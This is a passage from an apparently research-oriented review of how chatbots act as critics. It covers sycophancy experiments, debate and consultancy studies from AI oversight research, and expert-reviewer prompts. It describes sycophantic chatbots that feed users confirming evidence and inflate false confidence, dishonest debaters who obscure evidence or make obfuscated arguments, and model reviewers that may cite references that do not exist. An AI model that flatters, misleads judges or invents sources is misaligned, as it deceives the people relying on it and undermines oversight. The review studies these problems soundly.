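Uneven dropout also complicates the comparison. Of the people given random sequences, 16.1% gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of those with the confirming chatbot. If the most confused people left, the random chatbot's discovery rate is too high. But dropout probably explains little of the difference in discovery. If the groups started out equal in size, counting everyone who gave no final guess as a failure would lower the random chatbot's rate to about 25% and the disconfirming one's to about 13%.

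The effects on confidence were far larger. Between the first guess and the last, average confidence rose by 9.5 points with the confirming chatbot and 5.4 with the default one. It fell by 20.6 points with the disconfirming chatbot and 56.8 with the random one. Even among people who never found the rule, confidence rose by 10.5 points with the confirming chatbot and fell by 15.8 with the disconfirming one. Contradiction clearly made people less sure of wrong answers, but it is uncertain whether it helped them find the right one. Most people who saw random sequences didn't find the rule either, but they were appropriately much more doubtful by the end.

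### How a rational person goes wrong

Batista and Griffiths argue that even a perfect Bayesian, someone who always updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule, would be misled, so these results need not come from human bias.

Suppose that a person has seen some data d₀ and gives each hypothesis h a probability p(h | d₀). They pick one hypothesis, h*, with a chance equal to its probability, and tell the chatbot about it. An impartial chatbot ignores h* and draws new examples d₁, …, dₙ from the true process. Bayes' rule then gives

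log p(h | d₀, …, dₙ) = log p(h | d₀) + Σ log p(dᵢ | h) + constant

where the constant is the same for every hypothesis. As n grows, the sum approaches n times the average value of log p(d | h) for examples from the true process. This average is highest for the hypothesis whose predictions are closest to the truth. Because it is multiplied by n, it eventually outweighs whatever the person believed at the start, and they approach the truth.

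A sycophantic chatbot instead draws d₁ from p(d | h*), the examples that would be typical if the person's guess were right. The person doesn't know this and updates as before. To find their average belief in h afterwards, take the belief that each possible d₁ would produce and weight it by how often d₁ turns up:

Σ [p(d₁ | h) p(h | d₀) / p(d₁ | d₀)] × p(d₁ | d₀) = p(h | d₀)

The square brackets contain Bayes' rule. The last factor on the left is the chance of seeing d₁, averaged over all the guesses that the person might have given the chatbot. This equals the denominator of Bayes' rule, so the two cancel, and average belief equals its starting value. The same holds for every later round.

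However, an individual who keeps receiving examples drawn from h* will become steadily more confident in h*, for the same reason that impartial examples lead people to the truth.

Suppose that only two rules are possible, "even numbers that go up by two" and "all even numbers", and that the second is true. After seeing 2-4-6, people think the first is 80% likely. Suppose also that one in ten even sequences goes up by two. Of 100 people who consult the sycophantic chatbot, 80 propose the first rule. The chatbot shows them a sequence that goes up by two, and their confidence in the false rule rises to 98%. The other 20 propose the true rule. Eighteen of them see a sequence that doesn't go up by two and become certain of the true rule, while two see one that does and become 98% sure of the false rule. Average belief in the true rule is still 20%, but everyone is now certain or nearly certain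 of one rule or the other. An impartial chatbot would have shown 90 of the 100 a sequence that ruled out the false rule.

The chatbot's examples are all true, and people reason soundly from them except that they treat them as independent evidence. If they knew how the chatbot worked, they would realise that it would have produced the same kind of example whether or not their guess was true. The example then has a likelihood ratio of 1, as does an objection from a critic that always objects.

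The exact balance depends on assuming that people pick guesses in proportion to their probabilities. If all 100 people proposed the more likely rule, they would all see a sequence that went up by two, and average belief in the truth would fall from 20% to about 2%. So the result may understate the harm sycophantic chatbots do.

PPC Land's *Always sycophantic chatbots deluded 50% of simulated users, MIT model finds* describes a related model from MIT researchers. The chatbot privately looks at several data points, then gives whatever reply will most increase the user's confidence in the opinion they just expressed. The simulated users are also ideal Bayesians.

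### Why contradiction did worse than independence

The derivation covers agreement and independence but not contradiction, so the 14.1% needs another explanation.

The disconfirming chatbot's sequences had to obey the true rule, so it could contradict a guess only if the guess was wrong. No permitted sequence would contradict a participant who guessed "all even numbers", for example. A model told to attack a research argument has no such restriction and can object to a sound one. The experiment therefore tested contradiction under very favourable conditions, and the raw discovery rate was still only about half the rate with random sequences.

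One possible reason is that a contradiction is aimed at the guess as the person stated it. Batista and Griffiths give 2-8-14 as an example reply to "increases by 2", which refutes that guess but fits a similar one, "increases in equal steps". If the next sequence were 2-4-10, the participant could switch to "increasing even numbers", and the game would then be over. A random sequence such as 48-6-20 rules out all three guesses at once. Three different numbers in random order fail to increase five times out of six, so two random sequences would nearly always have ruled out every guess that requires the numbers to increase. Contradiction might have done better in a longer game.

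Similarly, a critic that attacks a claim as worded could lead an author to revise the wording repeatedly without fixing the argument's main error. Someone who had worked on the same question without seeing the draft might have taken an entirely different approach.

An author could get part of this benefit by asking a chatbot the research question in one conversation and showing it the draft only in another. The experiment did not test this, but it takes little effort to try. The question should be neutral. Batista and Griffiths mention research on web searches, where people often type something like "caffeine health risks" when "caffeine health effects" would return a fairer sample.

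The game resembles research only loosely. Every even sequence is relevant to the rule, whereas a random fact about caffeine is probably irrelevant to a particular argument about it. The researchers could draw examples from the truth because they had written the rule, and no chatbot can do that for an open question. Participants had no reason to care about their guess, and the median participant finished in under six minutes, while an author may have spent a year on their argument. The chatbot supplied only data, but a critic also supplies reasons that the author can check. The results probably apply more directly to people who use chatbots to gather evidence than to those who ask them for objections.

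### Sycophantic advice that still helps

The number game had no condition without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether people would have done better alone. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) included such a condition, and its results are more encouraging.

In one experiment, 1,510 people in the US each made ten decisions from a set of 30, which ranged from estimating a tax bill to sharing money with a stranger. People first said which way they were leaning. They then decided either alone or after about three minutes with a chatbot, which was either an ordinary one or one with an extra instruction to help them feel confident in their leaning. Even the ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised favoured the user's leaning, compared with 77% for the other chatbot.

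Talking to the ordinary chatbot brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together by 0.22 standard deviations. The more sycophantic chatbot had no significant effect. In a survey of 249 researchers, 82% predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would move such people further apart.

Moving away from a first impression is not necessarily an improvement, but seven of the tasks had correct answers to check against. The table shows changes relative to deciding alone, in standard deviations, adjusted for differences between tasks and people.

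| Outcome | Ordinary chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot | p-value for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error on objective tasks | −0.12 | −0.04 | 0.093 |
| Certainty on objective tasks | +0.14 | +0.17 | 0.54 |
| Certainty on subjective tasks | +0.12 | +0.19 | < 0.001 |

Extra sycophancy may have reduced the benefit on objective tasks, but the evidence is weak. Without the adjustment, the more sycophantic chatbot reduced error by 0.10 standard deviations, close to the ordinary chatbot's 0.12. The difference was clearer on subjective tasks, where the more sycophantic chatbot raised certainty more than 1.5 times as much as the ordinary one did. Many research judgements, such as whether an analogy is apt, are like the subjective tasks in that nobody can easily check whether the extra certainty is justified.

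Some of the gain in accuracy probably came from the chatbot's ability to do arithmetic. A sycophantic chatbot that can calculate a tax bill is still useful, but that ability is little evidence that it would notice a flaw in an argument. Conlon and Schwardmann also suggest that people had neglected considerations on the other side, so hearing even a few of them was informative. In the number game, people's only information was the sequences the chatbot selected for them. This might explain why a sycophantic default did so badly in the number game and reasonably well in the other experiment.

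### Chatbots that challenge people

Neither of Conlon and Schwardmann's chatbots was meant to disagree. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) compared sycophantic and disagreeable chatbots in three experiments on four political topics, with 3,285 people. Short conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and disagreeable chatbots had the opposite effect. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, standard models had no effect in these experiments.

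Rathje and colleagues also separated the content of the conversations from their manner. One-sided facts accounted for the effect on extremity and certainty, while validation accounted for how much people enjoyed the conversation. A critic could therefore perhaps be polite, or even warm, without making the author overconfident, if it presents the facts on both sides. The agreeable chatbot in the number game is weak evidence for this too, because it praised everyone and its discovery rate was no lower than the default chatbot's.

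People saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased, although both kinds had been instructed to take a side. An author could easily dismiss a good objection in the same way, by mistaking disagreement for bias.

These experiments measured opinions on politics, so they cannot show whether anyone became more accurate. A chatbot that makes people less certain by disagreeing with them does harm if they were right. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that sycophantic advice about personal conflicts left people surer that they were in the right, but it has a similar problem. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that it compared sycophantic AI with an AI that resisted agreeing, so it does not show what effect either one had relative to no AI.

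Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, used a neutral AI to separate the effects of affirmation from those of challenge. Their challenging AI was a simulated critic, told to point out flaws and contradictions in the user's reasoning, although the conversations were about personal dilemmas. In a three-week study of 1,364 people, those with the sycophantic AI felt more certain of their views than those with the challenging AI, but not significantly more certain than those with the neutral one. This suggests that challenge lowered certainty more than affirmation raised it. The researchers had chosen situations in which the user's plan was questionable, so some loss of certainty was probably good. People still found the sycophantic conversations more helpful than either alternative.

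In another of their studies, 500 people talked briefly to all three AIs without knowing which was which, then chose the one they most wanted to keep talking to. Most (54.6%) chose the sycophantic AI, compared with the 33% expected by chance. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to. Those who preferred the challenging AI were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice. The groups were about equally likely to say that their chosen AI gave the most useful advice, so some people evidently value being challenged.

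A researcher who wants criticism might do better with a model that isn't required to disagree. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested an "objective" chatbot, which was told to judge claims on their merits and hold its position unless the user gave a good reason to change. They compared it with the same model without special instructions and with two sycophantic versions. When a simulated user kept pushing wrong answers to factual questions, the objective chatbot was accurate 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the default model and 8.7% for the most sycophantic version.

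In experiments with about 400 people, participants rated the objective chatbot as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and as less trustworthy than the default. Those who discussed policy questions with it were more likely to lose confidence in their opinion than those who used the default chatbot, but not significantly more likely to change their opinion. Other participants got feedback from the chatbots on emails they had written, and the quality of the final emails did not differ significantly across chatbots.

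That last result is disappointing, but it is weak evidence. With only about 50 people per chatbot, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate improvement. The emails were also simple, such as a complaint about receiving the wrong headphones, and left little room for reasoning errors that a more honest critic would have caught.

Studies of whether people prefer sycophantic chatbots have used different baselines. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, which was already sycophantic. Most of Ibrahim and colleagues' participants chose sycophancy, but the neutral AI in that study had no validating language. Naveed and Fain's results fit both findings, because people disliked the objective chatbot but rated the sycophantic versions no higher than the default. Developers may already have found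 roughly the amount of agreement that users like. If so, a researcher who chooses the most pleasant assistant will probably get one that agrees too much.

### Critiques attached to a user's work

Several research groups have built critics into work tools, hoping that a short, well-timed challenge will make users think. Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) call these challenges provocations in *It makes you think*. Their participants used an AI tool to shortlist either charities for grants or films for a family evening. The tool suggested criteria, and half of the participants also saw a short critique of each suggestion. One critique was that more detailed proposals do not guarantee success.

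The provocations criticised the AI's suggestions, and people may find this easier to accept than criticism of their own ideas. But the tool attached a provocation to every criterion it suggested, so it was another critic that always objected.

Twelve of the 24 participants received provocations. Drosos and colleagues concluded from interviews and think-aloud recordings that provocations could prompt critical thinking, depending on factors such as how urgent the task was and whether the person could act on the critique. They measured no significant effects on how varied the shortlists were, how often people reflected aloud, or how much they trusted the tool. Shortlists were more varied with provocations in both tasks, but each comparison had only six people per group, and a more unusual shortlist is not necessarily better.

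A study of this size can show how people use a critic and what annoys them about it, but it is almost useless for ruling out an effect. With 12 people per group, a difference must be about 1.2 standard deviations for an experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it. That is roughly ten times the improvement in accuracy that Conlon and Schwardmann found.

*Critical Inker* (Hugenroth, Danry and Maes, 2026) describes a tool that criticises an essay only where it detects a problem. A language model first maps the claims and the reasons for them, then checks whether each reason, if true, would support its claim. In one version, the tool highlights the faulty steps and explains them. In the other, a Socratic chatbot (one that teaches by asking questions) asks about one fault at a time without revealing it, and adds a reminder to the text only after the writer has identified the problem. The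 questions may help, since people in an earlier experiment cited by Hugenroth and colleagues were better at spotting flawed reasoning when an AI phrased its explanations as questions.

The tool's questions can be diagnostic only if it identifies faults correctly. It judged 87 of 100 test inferences correctly, but these were pairs of sentences from a standard dataset and much simpler than most research arguments. If it had the same error rate on sound inferences, it would raise two or three false alarms in an essay with 20 sound steps.

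Only seven people tried the tool, three with highlighting and four with the chatbot. One said the chatbot "let me think for myself instead of just writing it for me." Another complained that it asked a question the next few sentences already answered, but said that arguing with it still encouraged them to develop the point. These comments are useful to the tool's designers, but they aren't evidence that anyone's essay improved or that the chatbot worked better than highlighting.

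Expertise may affect who benefits from such tools. *Promoting Critical Thinking With Domain-Specific Generative AI Provocations* (von Davier, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes how people reacted to two tools, each with about a dozen users. One asks questions about works of art, and the other challenges software developers about privacy risks. People who knew the subject well sometimes found the challenges redundant or condescending, while novices sometimes treated the tool as an expert and may have given its suggestions too much weight.

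## Two simulated opponents and a human judge

An author can also have two models debate a question in front of a judge. Experimenters usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for one answer and the judge can question it. They generally assign the consultant's answer at random, so it has to defend a false one half the time.

AI safety researchers study these procedures because people may need to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. The judge can't work out the answer alone and must rely on models that may be misleading. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that a person deciding whether to accept a single model's answer is in much the same position as the judge in consultancy. An author who asks a chatbot for the case against a draft is also in much the same position, except that the author already has a view and the chatbot always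 opposes it.

### Why a second side might help

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes training AI systems through debate. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The paper gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge may not have thought of either point, and Bob alone might never have mentioned passports, but in a debate each side has a reason to raise whatever the other leaves out.

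Each opponent argues for its assigned answer whether or not that answer is right, as any assigned critic would, so the judge can learn only from how well each case holds up against the other.

The same paper gives a second, more exact example. Suppose Alice states how many of the first 2²⁰ numbers, about a million, are prime. The judge can check whether one number is prime but doesn't have time to check them all. So Alice must also give separate counts for the lower and upper halves. If her total is wrong, at least one of these counts is wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, and they continue. After 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge can check.

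Irving and colleagues generalise this with complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. A judge who can make only quick checks can settle questions in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to verify, with the help of one advocate. Two perfect debaters would let the same judge settle any question in PSPACE, a class that contains NP, is probably much larger, and includes perfect play in many board games. Irving and colleagues present this as an analogy, since human judges are not algorithms and real debaters are not perfect.

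The prime-counting argument works only if Bob knows which half is wrong. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes how a dishonest debater can make an obfuscated argument, one so long and tangled that the opponent can only guess where the error is. Bob may be sure that the conclusion is false and still be unable to show the judge why. A research argument with dozens of plausible steps could have the same effect without anyone intending it.

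### Debates about a story the judge cannot read

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, tested debate with 19 people, most of them experienced university debaters. The judges answered hard questions about science fiction stories they had not read. The debaters had read the stories and could show the judge short quotations, which the software verified. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancy.

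In 52% of the consultancies the judge got wrong, the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence. In 46% of the debates the judge got wrong, the honest debater had missed an important argument or quotation. A more skilled consultant would be better at obscuring evidence, whereas a more skilled honest debater would miss less. But when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate and consultancy gave similar results.

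Debate did help once the model debaters improved. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used the same kind of task, and their human judges reached 88% accuracy after debates between models. More persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, while stronger consultants made them less accurate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports a further gain of about 4% from training models to win debates. Its model judge was told to trust only certified quotations.

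Quotations like these greatly help the honest side, because a debater can select them misleadingly but cannot invent them. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used weaker models as judges and tested a wider range of tasks. Debate beat consultancy on all of them. Compared with having the judge answer alone, debate improved accuracy when the debaters could see a text that the judge could not, and gave mixed results otherwise.

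This is discouraging for authors, who have usually read their own draft more carefully than anyone else. A debater might still contribute something the author doesn't know, such as a result from another field. But the author would then have to check that the result exists and supports the point. Judges in the experiments didn't need to do this because the quotations were certified.

### Judges who already have an opinion

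*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used judges who already had views on the topic, unlike the judges of the story debates, who had almost none. The judges were 34 people who accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. In each session, a judge said whether a specific claim about the disease was true, questioned GPT-4o debaters or a GPT-4o consultant over three rounds, and then answered again. The models had reference sources to cite. There were 448 debate sessions and 448 consultant sessions.

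Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. Debate improved accuracy by about 7 percentage points both for people with mainstream views and for sceptics. Consultancy lowered the mainstream group's accuracy from 63.4% to 56.0% and raised the sceptics' from 59.3% to 64.3%. The reason is not obvious, and the evidence that the two groups responded differently is weak (p = 0.13).

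In 223 of the consultancy sessions, the consultant argued against the judge's initial answer, much as a simulated critic would. It changed the judge's mind in 75% of the sessions where the judge had been wrong, but also in 51% of those where the judge had been right. The likelihood ratio is therefore only about 1.5. An author who sees a 30% chance that their argument is flawed should raise that estimate to about 39% if such an opponent persuades them that it is.

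In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used less familiar subjects and stronger debaters. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, on 10 topics in science and technology, such as nuclear fusion, quantum computers and images of black holes. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that it funded exploratory research and then concluded that such flights were not viable.

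Judges first said which of two general views they held, such as whether or not anyone had built a reliable supersonic aircraft. About half held the false view. All the judges then saw a pair of statements, chose one, read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The debaters had no hidden text, and each person judged only one debate.

| Procedure | People | Accuracy before | After debate or consultancy | After discussion |
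|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | – |
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | – |
| Debate, then a related question | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | – |
| Debate, then discussion with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then discussion with two models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

After correction for multiple tests, only one gain in the table is significant, from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). These judges started well below the 50% expected from guessing, so a debate that confused them all into guessing would have raised their accuracy by nearly 9 points. The individual changes rule this out fairly well, because 19 of the 54 people who began with the wrong statement switched, but only 4 of the 38 who began with the right one did.

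We can calculate the same figures for the other procedure and for the COVID-19 experiment. The table uses a change of mind as the signal and shows how much more often it occurred when the judge had been wrong.

| Experiment | Changed their mind when wrong | Changed their mind when right | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 45% | 15% | 3.0 |
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 46% | 31% | 1.5 |
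| Carro and colleagues, debate | 35% | 11% | 3.3 |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 41% | 44% | 0.9 |

The ratio of 3.3 is imprecise, with a 95% interval from about 1.2 to 9, but two experiments with different topics and debaters gave similar results. If the ratio were also 3 for authors, an author's change of mind after a debate would raise the chance of a flaw from 30% to 56%. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, a change of mind after consultancy was no evidence.

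Consultancy raised judges' average confidence from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, while their accuracy slipped. After debate, average confidence rose less, from 58 to 68. The comparison is imperfect because the consultancy judges could ask questions, while the debate judges only read a transcript.

Among people who started with the wrong general view, debate raised accuracy from 20.0% to 44.4%, but more than half still chose the false statement. An author whose argument rests on a mistaken view of the field might well read a good debate about it and remain mistaken.

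Carro and colleagues also tested whether the benefit transfers to related questions. After reading a debate, 89 people answered a different question on the same general topic. They were right 58.4% of the time (95% interval 49% to 67%), which is not significantly better than guessing. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign of transfer because it is close to the 57.6% for the debated question. But the evidence is weak, because the interval for the difference is wide, running from 13 points lower on the related question to 15 points higher.

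The highest accuracy came from voting. Carro and colleagues used data they already had to form 72 groups of three people who had read the same debate, and weighted each person's vote by their confidence. The groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3% (p = 0.028). The members never voted together or knew about each other. Weighting the votes mattered little, since accuracy under a simple majority vote rose by the same amount, from 43.1% to 62.5%.

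Discussion was less useful than voting. People who discussed the debate with each other afterward became more confident, from 66 to 71, but no more accurate. An author who shows a debate to three colleagues should probably collect their verdicts before they discuss it.

### Models as judges

Having a model judge the debate as well would be convenient. Carro and colleagues tested eight models as judges, none of which is among the best now available. The table shows how often each model chose the true statement before and after reading the debate.

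| Judge | Before debate | After debate | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 0.068 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4% | 62.8% | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.2% | 58.6% | 0.48 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | < 0.01 |

The last three are small open models, and the order of the arguments had a large effect on their verdicts. Llama was right 83.3% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 42.4% when it came second. Anyone using a model as a judge should present the arguments in both orders and distrust a verdict that changes with the order.

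Models did no better as substitutes for a mistaken person. When the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to start from the false general view, debate lowered its accuracy from 13.1% to 8.1%, although the prompt also told it to change its mind if the arguments were strong enough. With the same instruction, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. Rahman and colleagues had a more favourable result with GPT-4o. When it played people like their human judges, its accuracy after debates was 78.5%, compared with 70.1% for the judges themselves. A model's response to a debate in character is evidently a poor guide to how an author would respond.

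Expanding panels of model judges from three to seven produced no significant gain. In three-judge panels made from copies of Claude Sonnet 4 and required to reach a consensus, minority judges changed their position 54% of the time and majority judges 5%. Panels of seven that mixed different models and personas did improve with discussion, from 58.3% to 64.3%.

### When the model is usually right

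In the table of model judges, most of the larger models were right at least 85% of the time before reading a debate, while people were right 57.6% of the time after reading one. On these questions, a person would have done far better to ask one of these models which statement was true than to have two models argue about it.

Consultancy is a rather weak competitor to debate because a consultant that must defend a randomly chosen answer is wrong half the time, whereas a model that gives its own opinion may be right much more often. Kenton and colleagues also let models choose their side, and wrong answers still convinced judges less often in debate than in consultancy.

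In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked 192 participants four questions each on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants discussed the questions with a model that they knew was usually, but not always, right. They were right 55% of the time before talking to it and 71% afterwards. The model alone was right 75% of the time, so they would have done better to accept its answer every time (p = 0.007 for the difference).

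Half of the participants first read arguments from the model for both possible answers, as in a one-round debate without replies. This did not significantly improve overall accuracy, but in an exploratory analysis it helped on the questions that the model had got wrong, which is the kind of case where an author most needs a critic. Reading both sides also made people move less towards the model's answer.

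A second experiment gave people more time and let them research online. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions, spending about 20 minutes on research per question after seeing GPT-4's answer. Their research made them more confident in that answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. People who check some of an answer's claims and find them true can easily feel that they have checked its conclusion too.

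Half of the freelancers also had a list of questions from GPT-4 to guide their research. This half was right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for the other half. Experts thought only about 40% of the questions would help a non-expert. Ten people who did the research with no AI help also averaged 73%, and two of them did better than all 106 others. With so few people, this is only suggestive, but it is a reason for authors to write down their own doubts about an argument before reading a model's.

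### Presentation and substance

A judge who can't check an answer may reward the side that argues more fluently. In *This House Debates AI* (2026), Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues had Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model, compete in 100 Oxford-style debates against 20 experienced human debaters. Five people rated each anonymised debate. The model won 51.2% of the time and ranked sixth of the 21 debaters.

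It generally scored higher than the humans on qualities of presentation, such as clarity, confidence and formality, and about the same on most qualities of substance, including evidence and originality. The scores reflected the raters' impressions, and nobody checked which side was right or whether the evidence was accurate. The raters' own opinions tended to move towards the side they thought had won.

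When two copies of one model debate, any advantage in presentation largely cancels out, but it doesn't when a single model criticises a human author's draft. A confident, well-organised objection may seem stronger than the author's untidy reasons for the opposite view, even if those reasons are better. The author could partly correct for this by having the model write up both sides in the same style and comparing the two versions.

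### From prepared answers to research arguments

In all the human experiments that measured accuracy, judges received two prepared answers that they had not written, one of which the researchers knew to be true. Both features make it harder to apply the results to an author testing their own work.

Refuting one of two answers establishes the other when exactly one of them is true, but a research argument and its rival can both be wrong. An argument can also reach a true conclusion through faulty reasoning, so a debate about the conclusion could end in victory for a bad argument. To find the faulty step, the models would have to debate that step, and someone would have to suspect it first. Some research questions also have no agreed answer to score a judge against.

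Judges who wrote the argument themselves are probably also harder to persuade. Carro and colleagues chose topics on which people had weak beliefs, and the average judge began with a confidence of 58 out of 100. Authors are usually more confident than that. Rahman and colleagues found that judges who began wrong changed their minds after 62% of debates if their initial confidence was 40 or below, but after only 33% if it was above 70. An author also has a reputation at stake, and can probably think of reasons to dismiss a good point much faster than a stranger could.

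A colleague who did not write the paper is much more like the judges in these experiments than its author is. The most promising use of debate may therefore be to pick one disputed factual premise, have two models argue about it with sources, and give the transcript to a few colleagues, who could vote separately without being told which side the author favours. However, the evidence for debate comes from questions on which one answer was definitely true. Before setting up a debate, the author should also try asking a good model, in neutral words, whether the premise holds.

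## Telling a model to be an expert reviewer

Giving a model a persona, such as a hostile reviewer or a leading expert, can only change which parts of its existing knowledge it uses, how readily it objects and how it words its response, because the persona adds no information about the subject.

### Two prompts for one draft

Suppose a draft argues that working from home makes people less productive. The evidence is a survey in which 400 employees of one company rated their own output. The author could ask for criticism in neutral words:

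> Is the argument in this draft sound? List any serious problems and quote the passage where each one occurs. If there are none, say so.

Or the author could put a persona instruction in front of the same request:

> You are a distinguished labour economist, well known for your scepticism about survey research. Is the argument in this draft sound? List any serious problems and quote the passage where each one occurs. If there are none, say so.

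The words "labour economist" should change which topics the review covers. It should contain more about whether the people who chose to work from home already differed from their colleagues, and less about the wording of the questionnaire, which a psychologist might have noticed. The word "distinguished" will probably make the review sound more technical and authoritative, perhaps with references to earlier studies, some of which may not exist.

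Telling the model to be sceptical is the riskiest part of the prompt. It should make the model object more often to both flawed and sound drafts, so an objection could become stronger or weaker evidence of a flaw. Unlike the neutral question, it also suggests that the author expects the model to find problems. The model is therefore less likely to reply that there are no serious problems, even when that is correct.

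Researchers have mostly not tested these predictions, but an author could check them by running both prompts several times on a sound draft and on a copy with a planted flaw.

### An expert prompt and 600 papers

Yang, Thelwall and He (2026), in *Beyond Human-Likeness*, compared human and AI reviews of 11,560 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, a large machine-learning conference. The AI reviewer was Gemma 3 27B, an open model that is far from the best available. The same model reported clear errors in nearly every article in Thelwall's study of retractions.

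The baseline prompt requested weaknesses and questions, much as the conference's own form does. For 600 of the papers, the researchers also used an expert prompt in the same format, with instructions to stress matters such as the importance of the problem, alternative explanations, and whether the evidence supported the claims. Because this prompt listed what an expert would look for, it went beyond a persona instruction and should have had an advantage.

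The researchers split every review into separate points and classified each weakness in two ways, first by what it criticized. Criticisms of facts or procedures counted as low-level, such as a complaint that a study ran too few trials. Criticisms of the paper's concepts or significance, or of the authors' awareness of its limits, counted as high-level. A complaint that the paper's theory is circular would fall into this second group.

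The second was the structure of the criticism, scored with the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument. A bare claim scored 1, a claim with evidence scored 2, and a claim with a reason connecting it to the evidence scored 3. Wider support for that reason scored 4, and addressing a counterargument scored 5. Yang and colleagues called a weakness "expert-like" if it was high-level and scored at least 3.

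| Measure | Human reviewers | Gemma, baseline prompt | Gemma, expert prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of weaknesses that were high-level | 0.446 | 0.377 | 0.406 |
| Average argument score (1 to 5) | 1.58 | 1.77 | 2.96 |
| Share of weaknesses that were "expert-like" | 0.088 | 0.116 | 0.377 |
| Share of questions that pointed towards a revision | 0.437 | 0.364 | 0.307 |

The expert prompt closed about two-fifths of the gap in high-level criticism, a modest change of three percentage points. It had a much larger effect on how often high-level weaknesses came with a reason. Dividing the third row by the first suggests that about 93% did under the expert prompt, compared with 31% under the baseline prompt and 20% in the human reviews.

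But a criticism scores higher for including a reason, whether or not the reason is good. A human reviewer's correct comment that "this result is already known" scores 1, while an elaborate misunderstanding can score 5. When nearly all the major criticisms come with reasons, it may be harder for an author to tell which of them matter.

Gemma also listed fewer weaknesses under the expert prompt, averaging 7.6 per paper, compared with 13.5 across all the papers under the baseline prompt. About 3 weaknesses per paper were high-level with the expert prompt and 5 without it. The comparison is rough because the two averages cover different sets of papers, but the expert prompt seems to have raised the share of high-level criticism partly by reducing other criticism. An author short of time might still prefer the shorter list.

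Gemma also did the classifying, which is a limitation of the study. When people checked 150 of the weaknesses, they agreed with Gemma 78% of the time about which were high-level, but only 65% of the time about which contained reasoning (a kappa of 0.31, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The largest effect of the expert prompt is therefore on one of the least reliable measures. A second model, Qwen3-32B, agreed with people much better, and most of the differences between humans and the baseline prompt remained with the models' roles swapped.

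### Accuracy, depth and invented details

If expert personas gave models better access to their knowledge, accuracy should improve on questions with right answers. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested this with nine open models on 27 tasks in subjects including law, history and algebra. Expert personas either improved accuracy or made no significant difference on 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert. In the best case, Llama 3.1 70B improved on 37% of tasks and got worse on none. In a bad case, Gemma 2 27B got worse on 22% and improved on 11%.

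Narrowing the assigned expertise raised accuracy slightly, by about 0.8 percentage points at each step from a broad expert (history) to a focused one (ancient history) to a niche one (Minoan civilisation).

Irrelevant details also lowered accuracy. When the researchers told the models that they had a particular name or favourite colour, accuracy fell by almost 30 points in the worst case. That figure exaggerates the typical harm because it comes from the worst of twelve names or six colours, and the worst of twelve would look bad even if names only added noise. But a regression covering all the names and colours also found a drop on average. Giving a simulated reviewer a name and a hobby therefore probably makes the review slightly worse.

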